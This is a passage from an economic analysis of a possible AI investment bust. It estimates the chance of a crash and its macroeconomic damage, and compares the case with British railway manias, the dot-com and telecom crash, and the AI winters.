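But unusually dense warnings were somewhat informative. When the researchers picked one bubble month and one ordinary month at random, the index was higher in the bubble month 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. For the dot-com bubble, the figure was 94 per cent. After the index rose, the Nasdaq tended to do poorly over the next year or two, even when the researchers allowed for inflation, interest rates and valuations.

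The highest estimate of the chance that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026, 97 per cent, made headlines. The same model gave 92 per cent for 2000 and 97 per cent for 2007. The estimate measures how closely conditions resembled those in earlier bubbles. Kurir points out that this is not the chance of a crash, and Portfolio reports that warnings often came months or even years before the peak.

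There are also reasons to doubt the 97 per cent estimate of a bubble. Two alternative models gave only about 40 per cent, still well above the historical average, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of model. The researchers also admit that their language models were trained on text about past crashes. A model trained on accounts of October 1929 may rate an article from that summer as more alarming than a reader did at the time.

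Other research suggests that talk of a bubble is a good sign. *Bubble Beliefs* found that the media almost never used the word "bubble" during past booms that ended in busts, according to The Irish Times' *Could all the AI bubble warnings actually be a positive?* (2025). Yahoo is a typical case. By the time its shares collapsed, the proportion of articles that treated it as a bubble had fallen to about half its level in 1997 and 1998, according to Klement's *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*.

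Owen Lamont of the investment firm Acadian argues the opposite in *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles*. He quotes New York Times headlines from 1929 about a "speculative orgy" and others from March 2000 that said outright that shares were in a bubble. The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, because people in 1929 argued constantly about speculation but seldom said "bubble". It is also partly about scope. *Bubble Beliefs* looked at individual shares, while Lamont's examples concern the whole market, and a company's shares can drop out of the news while people are still arguing about the market.

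High valuations are no better than headlines for predicting when a bust will come. The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* shows, with data going back to 1990, that high valuations are fairly good at predicting low returns over a decade but useless over a single year.

### Surveys and bets

*Is the AI industry in a bubble?* reports that 54 per cent of the fund managers in Bank of America's October 2025 survey said AI shares were in a bubble, up from 41 per cent in September. The Nasdaq set its record a year later. The fund managers may have been right that prices were too high, but their answers did not help predict when prices would fall.

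In *This is what a bubble looks like*, Blakeley (2026) reports that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in mid-2026 that overexuberant investment in AI could end in a bust. In her summary, investors lose enthusiasm, investment and asset prices fall, and credit dries up because so much of the boom runs on debt. This warning helps people see what to watch for, but it can't be turned into a percentage. The Federal Reserve's autumn survey doesn't provide one either, because it counted how many market contacts were worried about AI and didn't measure how likely each of them thought a bust was.

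Betting prices imply probabilities. On Polymarket, for example, a contract that costs 20 cents and pays $1 if an event happens implies a chance of roughly 20 per cent. But that chance applies only to the event exactly as the question words it. Polymarket's question about the AI bubble has a mixed list of conditions, so its price doesn't give the chance of a fall in investment.

Private bets are even harder to use, because the odds can reflect little more than what two people were willing to accept. Remmelt Ellen, for example, made a bet with Marcus Abramovitch and soon came to think he had accepted bad odds.

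### A range for a collapse in investment

None of these methods directly gives the probability of a collapse in investment, defined earlier as a lasting fall of at least 30 per cent in the combined capital expenditure of four big technology companies before the end of 2028. One way to estimate that probability is to combine the chance of a share crash with the chance that a crash would bring spending down.

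A crash can be defined here as the Nasdaq Composite falling 40 per cent below its record of 6 October within the next two years. The option formula can also give a rough chance of this. The calculation assumes 5 per cent interest and yearly volatility of 25 to 30 per cent, which is a guess at what is normal for the index, not a market quote. On the day of the record, the chance of such a fall within two years would have been about 13 to 22 per cent. By 4 December the index was already down 12.4 per cent, so a further fall of 32 per cent would have been enough, and the chance of that within two years was about 25 to 36 per cent. The increase comes entirely from the fall since October and reflects no new information about AI.

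The effect is stronger for a single volatile share. Nvidia was about 34 per cent below its record on 1 December, so a further fall of 24 per cent would take it to half its peak. If its volatility were 60 per cent, as in Todd's example, the chance of touching that level within a year would have risen from 31 per cent at the record to about 71 per cent. At 45 per cent volatility, the chance would still be about 57 per cent. A forecast that an AI share will halve therefore means little without the starting price. China's STAR50 index, which includes AI shares, has already fallen far enough to count as a crash in *Bubbles for Fama*.

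But most falls of this size don't become crashes. Only a third of corrections from all-time highs since 1983 even became bear markets. In the five years before its peak in March 2000, the Nasdaq had at least a dozen corrections of more than 10 per cent and recovered from every one, according to *How to spot a bubble bursting*. Crashes also tend to be faster than this sell-off. The Irrelevant Investor, a blog, notes that in 17 of the 21 crashes in *Bubbles for Fama* the industry lost at least a fifth of its value in a single month. The Nasdaq 100 finished November a little over 4 per cent down.

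Even if the market fell much further, it would not necessarily keep falling. Goetzmann and colleagues found 47 overlapping periods in which the American market had dropped at least 30 per cent in a year. A year later, it was down a further 30 per cent in 13 cases and had fully recovered in seven. After five years, it had fully recovered in 21 cases and had fallen further in six. Neither the Nasdaq nor the S&P 500 had fallen nearly that far in early December, so these counts would become relevant only if the sell-off got much worse.

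The record of corrections and the insurance premium in option prices are both reasons to put the chance of a crash below the option formula's estimate. The record of industries that had doubled is a reason to put it above that estimate, at least for chipmakers. A range of 15 to 40 per cent for the Nasdaq seems fair.

There is less evidence on whether spending would fall too. Todd wrote in a later reply to a reader that shares could crash without investment falling much, because the hyperscalers' revenues don't rise and fall much with the economy. He also thought such an outcome had become less likely since he first wrote about a crash, because the spending now depends more on debt and takes up a larger share of the hyperscalers' revenue. My guess is that the chance of a collapse in spending is between one third and two thirds if the Nasdaq crashes, and 5 per cent if it doesn't. The chance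 of a collapse before the end of 2028 is then between about 9 and 30 per cent.

The lower half of that range is probably more realistic, because signed leases and half-finished buildings would keep spending up for several quarters after a crash, so a crash in 2028 might come too late to count. The hyperscalers' spending plans for 2027 will be the best guide to how far to adjust the estimate. If they keep those plans after a fall in share prices like this autumn's, a collapse in investment becomes less likely, even if their shares don't recover.

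## Estimating the economic damage

An AI bust would affect people who have nothing to do with AI in three main ways. Households would spend less as their shares lost value, companies would stop ordering buildings and equipment, and lenders would take losses and become less willing to lend. Simple arithmetic gives a rough size for the first two effects, but the third is much harder to estimate, and most of the severe scenarios depend on it.

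### Lower share prices and household spending

People tend to spend a little more when their shares rise and a little less when they fall. Economists call this the wealth effect and measure it in cents of yearly spending per dollar of wealth. Baker uses the common estimate of 3 cents, and a range of 2 to 4 cents allows for some uncertainty.

Dario Perkins, head of global macro at the research firm TS Lombard, thinks an AI bust could wipe out $20 trillion of wealth, according to a Barron's article on Mint. If each dollar of lost wealth reduces yearly spending by 2 to 4 cents, spending would fall by $0.4 to $0.8 trillion a year, or 1.2 to 2.4 per cent of America's annual output of about $33 trillion.

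This is probably too high. Some of the shares belong to foreigners, whose losses have little effect on spending in America. If foreigners bear a fifth of the loss, $16 trillion remains. Some of that wealth will also have been gained too recently to have affected spending. Strategists at Oxford Economics say a change in household wealth typically takes five quarters to feed through fully, so if shares soar and then fall back within a year, many households will not have spent the gain and will have less to cut. If this is true of a quarter of the remaining $16 trillion, spending falls by $240 to $480 billion, or 0.7 to 1.5 per cent of output. Both fractions are assumptions, but they show that reasonable corrections can remove 40 per cent of the effect.

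The sell-off up to early December was far smaller than this. Baker put the whole American stock market at around $80 trillion at the start of November. If all of it had fallen by 6.7 per cent, as the S&P 500 had by 4 December, the loss would be about $5.4 trillion. At 3 cents per dollar lost, with no corrections, spending would fall by about $160 billion a year, or half a per cent of output, but only if prices stayed down.

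Baker considers a much bigger crash. If shares fell to their historical average price relative to earnings, the loss would be around $40 trillion. He uses a range of $30 to $40 trillion, which would reduce spending by $0.9 to $1.2 trillion at 3 cents per dollar lost. He expects the damage to spread beyond AI companies because it did after the dot-com boom, when even General Motors and McDonald's took big hits. But shares need not return to their average valuation, so his figures are better read as a severe case than as a central forecast.

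Shares make up about 35 per cent of American households' net wealth, compared with 26 per cent at the height of the dot-com boom in 2000, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis reported by Sofokleous10, a Greek news site.

Households, on the other hand, are in less danger from debt than they were in 2008. The May edition of the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) explains that people with heavy debts may have to cut spending if they lose income or their assets fall in value, which hurts the economy and causes losses for investors. Citing the Fed's later edition, 樊 reported that by November household debt was below its historical median relative to output and most homeowners had substantial home equity. Car loans were the exception, with arrears well above normal.

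### Cancelled data-centre orders

Baker estimates that AI investment in the United States is close to $1 trillion a year, or roughly 3 per cent of output. If it all stopped, American output would fall by less than that, because much of the money goes abroad. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, estimated that about 75 per cent of data-centre investment is imported. IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options* covers the 12 November discussion with the economists Paul Krugman and Jared Bernstein in which he gave the figure.

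Based on Furman's figure, a complete halt in investment would cost American producers about $250 billion a year, or 0.75 per cent of output. A 30 per cent fall, the size used earlier to define a collapse, would cost them only about 0.2 per cent. Neil Shearing, chief economist at Capital Economics, similarly told Barron's that an investment bust could take 0.3 percentage points off growth. Perkins adds that building data centres employs too few people for the job losses to be large.

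These small numbers are consistent with Barclays' estimate, cited in the Journal's analysis, that AI investment produced a quarter of American growth over the past year. Growth depends on the change in investment, not on its level. If investment rises from $600 billion to $1 trillion, it adds $400 billion to demand that year. If it stays at $1 trillion the next year, it adds nothing further, although the builders are as busy as before. Furman put the boom's contribution to growth at 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. Much of that could disappear without a bust if companies just stopped increasing their spending.

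Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, objects to this kind of subtraction. A reader had asked him whether an international agreement to slow AI would burst the bubble and wreck the economy. He replied that people who subtract data centres from growth wrongly assume that everything else would stay the same. In a market economy, the resources that now go into AI would otherwise be used for something else.

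The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) offers some support for this, saying that AI investment increases the demand for capital, which may be pushing up real interest rates around the world. If so, an end to the boom would make it cheaper to borrow for other things, such as houses or power stations. Moving work to those projects would take time, though. An electrician can change building sites fairly quickly, but somebody has to plan the new site and borrow money for it, perhaps from a lender who has just lost money on data centres. So the argument is much stronger for a gradual slowdown, which is what the reader asked about, than for a crash.

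Imports limit the damage to the United States but shift it to other countries. If three quarters of the money goes abroad, foreign suppliers would lose most of the orders, and Krugman and Perkins both expect Taiwan and South Korea to suffer most. Investors there have also bought a lot of technology shares, so both countries could lose orders and savings at the same time. An estimate that counts only American output leaves out most of this damage.

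### Losses at lenders

Suppose a neocloud has a loan due in 2027 and can't refinance it. It defaults, and the lender is left with chips worth less than the loan. If the lender is a fund, its investors may ask for their money back. The fund then has to sell other assets or stop making new loans, and a company that has never bought an AI chip can't borrow as a result.

*The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, by Lichtenberg (2026), describes who holds the debt. The riskier parts belong to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend mostly to smaller businesses) and other private lenders. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, utilities and some of those private lenders. That total includes money lent to some of the safest companies in the world, so it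 far overstates what the banks could lose.

Private lenders are probably the weaker point. Many of these funds have promised to lend on demand, according to *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), a summary of research at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In a squeeze, borrowers would all draw on those promises at once, and the funds might have to refuse credit to the companies that needed it most. Some business development companies were already limiting withdrawals by November, according to 樊.

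Forced selling can also spread losses without any default. An investor who buys shares with borrowed money has to provide more cash when the shares fall, and may have to sell some to get it, which pushes prices down further. This happened on a small scale in July, when losses on concentrated AI bets forced the hedge fund Situational Awareness to sell, as Realtid's *IMF* reports. Hedge funds' share positions and the borrowing behind them have grown from 10 to around 15 per cent of advanced economies' output since 2024.

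The IMF has grown more concerned about how far an AI crash might spread. In October 2025 its chief economist at the time, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that companies were paying for the boom mainly with equity, so a correction need not reach the wider financial system. The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* (2026) reports that a year later hyperscalers accounted for 10 per cent of the bonds issued worldwide by companies with good credit ratings, up from less than 1 per cent in 2024. It also quotes Athanasios Vamvakidis of the IMF, who said that a correction "will affect the real economy".

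The IMF also counted 14 circular deals since 2023, in which investors provided about $300 billion in equity, alongside $650 billion in debt, in return for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If one of the companies receiving the money got into trouble, its debt would therefore lose value and its backers would lose sales.

The IMF tested how banks would cope with a downturn set off by an AI slowdown and trouble in bond markets, and found their capital robust overall, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. But banks with 22 per cent of the world's banking assets would end up with too little capital, up from 18 per cent in the previous year's test. Since the test combined two shocks, it probably overstates the harm an AI bust alone would do to banks.

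The Bank of England's report, published on 26 November, is also mixed. It calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says this makes stress more likely to spread. But it says that the recent market swings had spread only a little and that Britain's financial system had coped well. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) notes that some private credit funds had become choosier about AI deals, which limits what they can lose later.

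According to Sofokleous10, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School estimates that a collapse today would cost lenders about $50 billion on data-centre loans, a loss the financial system could manage. If borrowing grows as expected and the collapse comes in about two years, the losses could reach $2 trillion.

The second figure looks high. The Fed estimates that publicly traded debt for advanced computing is a little over $1.1 trillion. At this year's pace of borrowing, and if nobody repaid anything, it would reach about $2.7 trillion in two years, so lenders would have to lose roughly three quarters of it for losses to total $2 trillion. Private loans would add to the debt, but nobody knows by how much. It is more convincing that losses would grow the longer the boom lasts, because each year of borrowing leaves lenders with more to lose. If a bust is coming, an early one would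 therefore probably do less financial damage.

### Will there be a recession?

Economists who agree on many of these facts still give very different forecasts.

| Forecaster | What goes wrong | Forecast for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Krugman | The AI bubble bursts | Recession almost certain, probably worse than after the dot-com boom, with a slow recovery |
| Baker | $30–40 trillion of share wealth is lost and data-centre building nearly stops | A big hit at first, then a recovery if the government spends enough |
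| Perkins | $20 trillion of wealth is lost and capital expenditure plunges | Mild downturn |
| Furman | Shares fall 30% and data-centre building stops | Not necessarily a recession |
| Shearing | AI investment falls sharply | Slower growth, but no recession from this alone |
| Yglesias | AI investment slows | The economy could adjust |

The size of the assumed loss in share values explains much of the disagreement. Perkins assumes a loss of $20 trillion. After corrections for foreign owners and unspent gains, and including the $250 billion that American producers would lose if data-centre building stopped, the total damage is $490 to $730 billion, or 1.5 to 2.2 per cent of output. The American economy normally grows by around 2 per cent a year, so this would cancel most or all of a year's growth. Furman's case is similar, because a 30 per cent fall in an $80 trillion market is a loss of $24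 trillion. With the same corrections, Baker's losses give 2.4 to 2.9 per cent, enough to make the economy shrink if all the damage came within a year.

The estimates for Perkins and Furman are close to the boundary between slow growth and a recession, so small changes in the assumptions can switch the forecast from one to the other. The arithmetic also leaves out three important effects. People who lose their jobs spend less, which leads to more job losses, and lenders may cut off credit, but interest rates may fall and help the rest of the economy.

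Based on the history of burst bubbles, Krugman expects unemployment to stay high for several years, even if the recession is short and shallow. One plausible reason is that cutting interest rates may help less than usual. When a central bank causes a recession by raising rates, it can usually end the recession by cutting them, because people still want the houses and cars they put off buying. But after an investment bubble, companies may already have more equipment than they can use, so cheaper loans give them little reason to buy more.

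Furman observes that share crashes alone have rarely caused recessions. This is compatible with Krugman's claim, which is about the end of a whole investment boom, not just a fall in prices. The dot-com crash fits both claims to some extent. The S&P 500 lost about half its value, and a fairly mild recession followed. Planet Money's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026), from the American broadcaster NPR, says the recession was mild partly because debt had played a smaller role in that boom.

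On these figures, a loss of $20 trillion would probably bring stagnation or a mild recession. "Almost surely" seems too strong unless shares fall much further or banks and other lenders cut lending across the whole economy. Krugman's warning about a slow recovery is harder to dismiss, because it depends more on how governments respond than on how deep the recession is.

### What limits the policy response

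In an ordinary downturn the central bank cuts interest rates and the government spends more or taxes less. Both would be harder than usual in 2027.

War in the Middle East has pushed up energy prices, and the IMF expects worldwide inflation of 4.7 per cent in 2026, according to The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026). Central banks have been raising rates in response. Of 33 large central banks the IMF follows, 14 had raised rates since the start of the second quarter, compared with two in the first. The US Federal Reserve might raise rates twice by the end of March, according to a 12 November headline linked in 樊's article. Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reported that the Bank raised its rate in October for the first time in more than three years, and that markets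 saw an 80 per cent chance of another rise in December.

The IMF thinks AI investment has been propping up demand while expensive energy holds it back, so a bust would relieve some of the upward pressure on prices. But data centres are not why oil is expensive, so a central bank could face rising unemployment while inflation was still above its target. It would then probably cut rates later and by less than it did after the dot-com crash.

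Sofokleous10 raises the possibility that long-term borrowing would stay expensive even if the Fed cut rates, because investors worry about government debt. But the ten-year yield fell during November's sell-off, which suggests otherwise.

The US government also has less room to borrow than it had in 2008. Investors hold federal debt worth more than 100 per cent of output, up from about 35 per cent before that crisis, and Bernstein put the yearly deficit at over 6 per cent. Politics could be a bigger obstacle. Krugman predicted that a bust in the next two years would bring no fiscal response, because the White House and Congress could not agree on one. Furman was less sure, recalling how aggressively President Donald Trump had responded to the Covid pandemic and suggesting that Trump might like to sign stimulus cheques again.

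Baker is much less worried about deficits. He argues that a country that prints its own currency can keep spending until it runs short of workers and materials, and that in a slump it has plenty of both. He would replace the lost demand with spending on education, health care, childcare and clean energy, which is why he has described a crash as good for most people in the long run. *Trillions Are Being Invested Into AI, And Now Economists Are Worried* (Piperides, 2025) quotes a 2025 report in which he calls the difficulty "a political obstacle, not an economic one".

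Baker's plan fits a slump with low inflation better than one with high energy prices. More public spending can put unemployed builders to work on schools, but it can't replace missing oil and would raise demand for energy. The political obstacle also matters a great deal for judging a bust, because if Krugman is right about Congress, people will go through the crash without getting the childcare Baker proposes.

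### Who pays, and the case against bailouts

Shareholders take the first losses. Many Americans own few or no shares, and Baker says that for the vast majority the stock market "is not the home team". But people with no shares can still lose their jobs in a recession, and may have much less to live on than shareholders do. Workers with retirement savings invested through 401(k) accounts could lose both savings and jobs. The timing matters most for people about to retire, because they have few years to wait for prices to recover.

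Baker is one of many people who came to believe after 2008 that the government had rescued the wrong side. The government and the Fed saved banks and insurers that had profited from the housing bubble, while millions of people lost their homes and jobs. Defenders of the rescue said it had prevented a second Great Depression. Baker replies that governments already know how to end a depression by spending money, and don't need to save particular companies to do it. A group of progressive Democrats in the House of Representatives has also publicly opposed rescuing AI companies or their financiers.

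Baker would let the losses fall roughly like this:

- AI companies that can't pay their debts go through ordinary bankruptcy.
- Failed banks lose their owners and top managers, but deposit insurance protects customers.
- Failed insurers go bankrupt too, but the federal government makes sure that most people still receive the annuities (regular retirement payments) they have paid for, since many state guarantee funds are too small.
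- People who lost money in their 401(k)s get no compensation, because they took the risk and would have kept the gains.

This is a good answer for an AI developer or a neocloud. Its chips and buildings survive bankruptcy, and taxpayers have no obvious reason to protect its owners. Also, if lenders expect a rescue, they will lend more, at lower rates, and the eventual losses will be bigger.

Public spending can replace lost demand, but it can't quickly replace a lender, and a healthy company may need a loan this month to pay its staff. When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, has an established procedure for closing it while keeping customers' money available, and it has done this often. There is no equivalent for bond funds and private credit funds, which hold much of the riskiest AI debt. If many of these funds stopped lending at once, the Federal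 Reserve would come under pressure to support credit markets, even if no policymakers wanted to save an AI company.

### Recessions and automation

An AI bust could also lead companies to replace more workers with AI, because the software would still work after a financial crash and a recession would give employers a reason to look for savings.

The main evidence comes from the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, whose work Planet Money describes. They studied American jobs that earlier waves of automation had threatened, and when the share of people working in them fell. They found that 88 per cent of the decline between 1990 and 2017 happened during recessions or in the months just before or after them.

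That concentration is striking because the three US recessions in those years lasted only 34 months in all, about a tenth of the period. Even with a year added on either side of each, they cover only about a third of it. The figure also shows that the jobs didn't come back. Employment falls in every recession, but the share of people in these jobs kept falling slowly between recessions, when it would have risen if the jobs had returned.

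Recessions may not have caused the automation. Employers may have bought the machines years earlier and waited for a bad year to lay people off, in which case the recession affected when jobs were lost more than how many. Some of the jobs may have moved abroad. Three recessions are also a small sample, and these jobs differ from many that generative AI might affect.

Furman fears the same pattern this time. If companies lay off workers in a recession and replace them with AI, they may never hire them back. "That terrifies me," he said. Perkins also mentions automation as a reason his forecast of a mild downturn could be wrong, since lasting job losses would slow the recovery.

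How likely this is depends on the kind of bust. If shares crash because competition has made AI too cheap to be profitable, employers will be able to buy a capable product at a low price just when they most want to cut costs. Low AI prices would then cause both the investors' losses and the layoffs. If AI itself disappoints, employers will be much less able to replace workers with it. If investors refuse to fund further losses, the surviving developers may have to raise their prices, which would make AI less attractive to companies trying to save money. Installing AI in a large business also takes time and money, and a recession leaves companies with less to spend.

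## What earlier investment busts left behind

After an AI bust, the data centres and power lines would still be there. Wilkins reports in *Tech Billionaires Are Quietly Rooting for AI Bubble to Collapse* that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, argues bubbles "can even be good" because society keeps the inventions. The economist Bill Janeway calls such booms "productive bubbles", a term DeLong (2025) quotes with approval in *Bubbles productive and unproductive*.

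Much of this is an argument for booms rather than busts. Investors have already spent the money by the time prices crash, and what they built would exist without the crash. Anyone who defends the bust itself has to show that it adds something, for example by stopping wasteful projects or making finished ones cheaper to use.

### Why a bubble might be worth its cost

The economic case is that investors in a mania fund projects that would benefit society but that cautious investors would refuse. If a company develops something useful, competitors imitate it, prices fall, and customers get most of the benefit. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American companies kept only 3.7 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. At that rate, a company that spent $100 million on a project worth $300 million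 to society would get back about $11 million.

But Nordhaus's figure measures how the value of innovations is divided, not how good the projects are. Investors in a mania will also pay for things that are worth nothing to anybody.

Carlota Perez, who studies the history of technology, sees bubbles as part of a longer cycle (summarised in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In the "installation period" of a technological revolution, which lasts 20 to 30 years, speculators pay for new infrastructure until the bubble bursts. A "deployment period" of similar length follows, in which the technology spreads through the economy and institutions adapt. Perez counts five such revolutions since the 1770s and treats AI as part of the fifth, the digital one.

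In The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), Perez says she has not seen a golden age without a crash. But she thinks governments also have to act to bring one about, as they did when they set up antitrust agencies and welfare states. She also warns that an AI crash could trigger "gigantic instability".

A golden age can also take a long time to follow a crash. Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, dates the full deployment of mass production to the boom of 1945 to 1971, which began 16 years after the crash of 1929 and followed a world war. Since 2005, Wladawsky-Berger has occasionally asked her when the digital revolution would reach its deployment period, and she kept answering that the two crashes of the 2000s had not been enough. If the delay can be this long, her theory is little help in predicting the first decade after an AI bust.

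*Boom*, by the investors Hobart and Huber, makes a different argument, that bubbles coordinate people. In the 1990s, internet providers made online shops worth building, the shops created demand for advertising, and advertising paid for free content that gave people another reason to go online. Each investment made the others less risky. *The Benefits of Bubbles*, an essay in the technology newsletter Stratechery, adds an example. In 1999, while competing with the browser company Netscape, Microsoft released a browser that could update part of a web page without reloading the rest. This feature later made office work in a browser practical, which weakened Microsoft's own hold on software.

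Hobart and Huber defend only some bubbles. They distinguish "inflection" bubbles, in which investors bet that the future will be very different, from the kind that produced the American mortgage crisis. But a bubble is much easier to classify once people know what it left behind.

Their choice of cases is also a problem. Bayesian Investor's *Boom* (2024), a review of the book, finds its claim somewhat true, partly because the book redefines "bubble" to include the taxpayer-funded Manhattan Project and Apollo programme. Hobart also told McKenzie, in *Boom, busts, and long term progress with Byrne Hobart*, that the book covers corporate laboratories such as AT&T's, which was funded by a telephone monopoly. These are good examples of generous funding for risky ideas, but they suggest a society can get such funding without a crash.

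The book also draws its cases from the great breakthroughs of the past century. According to *Are We Under-Bubbled?* in The New Atlantis, the book's argument is that a few massive successes more than outweigh the collapses. Checking that claim requires counting the collapses that left little behind.

### British railways

Britain had three railway manias, in the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s, and they turned out quite differently. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the first as a wildly speculative boom that made money for its investors in the end. Relative to the size of the economy, its cost was equivalent to about $2 trillion in the United States in 2010.

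The railway boom of the 1830s is probably the best single case for the productive-bubble thesis, though investors did not think it a success at first. Share prices crashed in 1837, and at the end of 1841 a railway newspaper was still complaining that almost any other investment would have paid better. Within two years harvests had improved, interest rates had fallen and dividends had risen. By 1843 railways connected almost all of England's major cities.

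The success helped set off a much bigger mania. Railway share prices more than doubled between 1843 and the autumn of 1845, according to *Democratising Speculation* (Quinn and Turner, 2020). From 1844 to 1848, Parliament approved nearly 9,800 miles of new line, when the country had started with about 2,000. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, puts the total investment at the equivalent of perhaps $4 trillion in the American economy of 2010, or about $9 trillion in today's. In the peak year, 1847, railway construction took roughly 7 per cent of Britain's output. Baker estimates that AI investment takes about 3 per cent of America's.

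An index of railway shares fell by 64 per cent between July 1845 and October 1849. Construction spending peaked two years after share prices did, and in 1850, when investors were in despair, it was still higher than in any year before 1845. Investors had already sunk so much money into half-built lines that it made sense to finish them and earn a little.

The mania failed financially because there were too many lines for the traffic. Railway revenue was £6 million in 1845, and Odlyzko calculates that investors were implicitly counting on £60 million by the early 1850s. Revenue in 1852 was £15 million. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, gives the East Anglian Railway as an extreme example. Its promoters expected each mile to cost £8,786 and bring in £1,070 a year, a return of 12 per cent before running costs. Each mile actually cost £18,342 and, as late as 1855, brought in £687 a year,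 or just under 4 per cent.

Shareholders took most of the losses. Charlotte Brontë wrote in 1849 that shares in the railway she had invested in, first sold at £50, had risen to £120 and then fallen to £20. Odlyzko describes most investors as new to the share market, but *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) disputes that they were naive. Railway shares never fell as low again that century, but people did not think the shares had properly rewarded the investors who paid for the railways.

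The rest of the country did better. The economic historian William Quinn told Harford that the crash had limited effects because banks had stayed out of the bubble. At its peak, railway construction employed about twice as many people as the British Army, as Odlyzko notes, and it may have spared Britain the depression and revolutions of continental Europe in 1848. The network more than tripled between 1843 and 1851, and by 1905 railways earned £109 million a year, far more than the optimists of the 1840s had hoped.

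But much of Europe got railways through central planning, so railways don't require a bubble. Quinn says the mania left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems. Odlyzko thinks it is debatable whether the 1860s mania did more good than harm. The 1840s crash did clearly help in one way, by stopping the waste from getting worse. By 1851 the network had grown by only about half the mileage approved since 1844.

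### Telecoms and the dot-coms

The crash of 2000 to 2002 hit two industries that had raised money in different ways. New internet companies, known as dot-coms, had mostly sold shares, so their failures mainly hurt shareholders. Telecoms companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cables for internet traffic, and many went bankrupt and couldn't repay their lenders.

Odlyzko estimates that new long-distance fibre in the United States cost in the order of $100 billion, and that licences for third-generation (3G) mobile networks in Europe cost a similar amount. The licence money went to governments, so much of what shareholders and lenders lost was a gain for taxpayers, whereas laying the fibre used up labour and materials.

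The builders had badly misjudged demand. Executives at WorldCom, one of the biggest, told audiences that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. It was roughly doubling every year, which was still fast enough to fill the cables eventually. Fibre that had looked wildly excessive in 2001 was fully used by 2010, according to Creative Strategies' *The AI Bubble Question*.

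The Nasdaq Composite lost 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its old record until 2015. Shareholders in companies such as Pets.com got nothing back, while those who held on to Amazon did extremely well.

Stratechery argues that bankruptcy made the modern internet cheap by making the fibre effectively free. This is the most direct claim that a bust did some good in itself, but it is only partly convincing. A company with idle cable and many rivals will rent it out at any price above its running costs, bankrupt or not. So the surplus made the fibre cheap, and bankruptcy mostly determined who paid for it. Bankruptcy did let new owners run the networks without the old debts, which probably kept some networks open.

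The dot-com boom also brought nearly the whole American population online and prepared a generation of workers for the web, as Stratechery points out. Those workers' skills were still useful after their employers went out of business.

### The AI winters

AI has already been through at least two busts, known as AI winters. An Indian Express column on whether an AI bust could be good dates them to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. They left almost nothing physical behind, and the sums involved were tiny by today's standards.

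In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had failed to deliver what its researchers had promised. Programs that worked on toy problems broke down on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities they had to search grew explosively. Britain then stopped funding AI research at all but a few universities. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA cancelled a grant for speech recognition worth about $3 million a year. Large-scale British funding returned only in 1983, with the Alvey programme, which was prompted in large part by fear of Japanese competition.

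The second winter was more like a market crash. In the 1980s companies had bought expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists, and special computers to run them. In 1987 cheaper general-purpose machines caught up, and the market for the special computers, worth around half a billion dollars, collapsed. Many expert systems also proved expensive to keep up to date. Their makers lost money, and researchers lost funding and jobs.

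Some research continued during an AI winter. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, are programs that learn from examples. An effective way to train them became widely known in 1986, and by the end of the decade researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs were using it to read handwritten postcodes. Their work could continue partly because AT&T, a profitable telephone company, paid for it. Google could similarly fund research after a bust today, since its search business doesn't depend on investors' enthusiasm for AI.

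The Indian Express says the AI winters pushed researchers towards machine learning, in which computers learn from data instead of following explicit rules, and so helped bring about the present boom. The timing fits, but work on neural networks had begun in the 1950s, long before the cuts. Neural networks also needed much faster computers and far more data than anyone had at the time. The result that convinced most of the field came in 2012, nearly two decades after the second winter ended, and nobody knows whether steady funding would have brought it sooner.

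### How long chips and data centres last

Rails and fibre last for decades, but much of the money in the AI boom has gone on chips. The hyperscalers spread the cost of their AI servers over five to six years in their accounts. According to Price of Thinking's *The boom*, the investor Michael Burry thinks a top chip is useful for only two or three years, because each new generation makes the last uncompetitive. The difference greatly affects profits, since a company that buys $60 billion of chips records a cost of $10 billion a year over six years, but $20 billion a year over three.

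According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University also thinks AI chips lose their economic value within a few years, and adds that heavy use wears them out. He doubts that a flood of three-year-old chips would help newcomers much, because established technology companies can afford the latest ones.

But a chip can lose most of its market value and still be worth running. When rental prices for AI chips collapsed in China, a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips still brought in about $10,000 a month, or about $1.70 per chip per hour. If a chip uses 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its power costs 13 cents an hour. The owner may never recover what the chip cost, but would lose more by switching it off.

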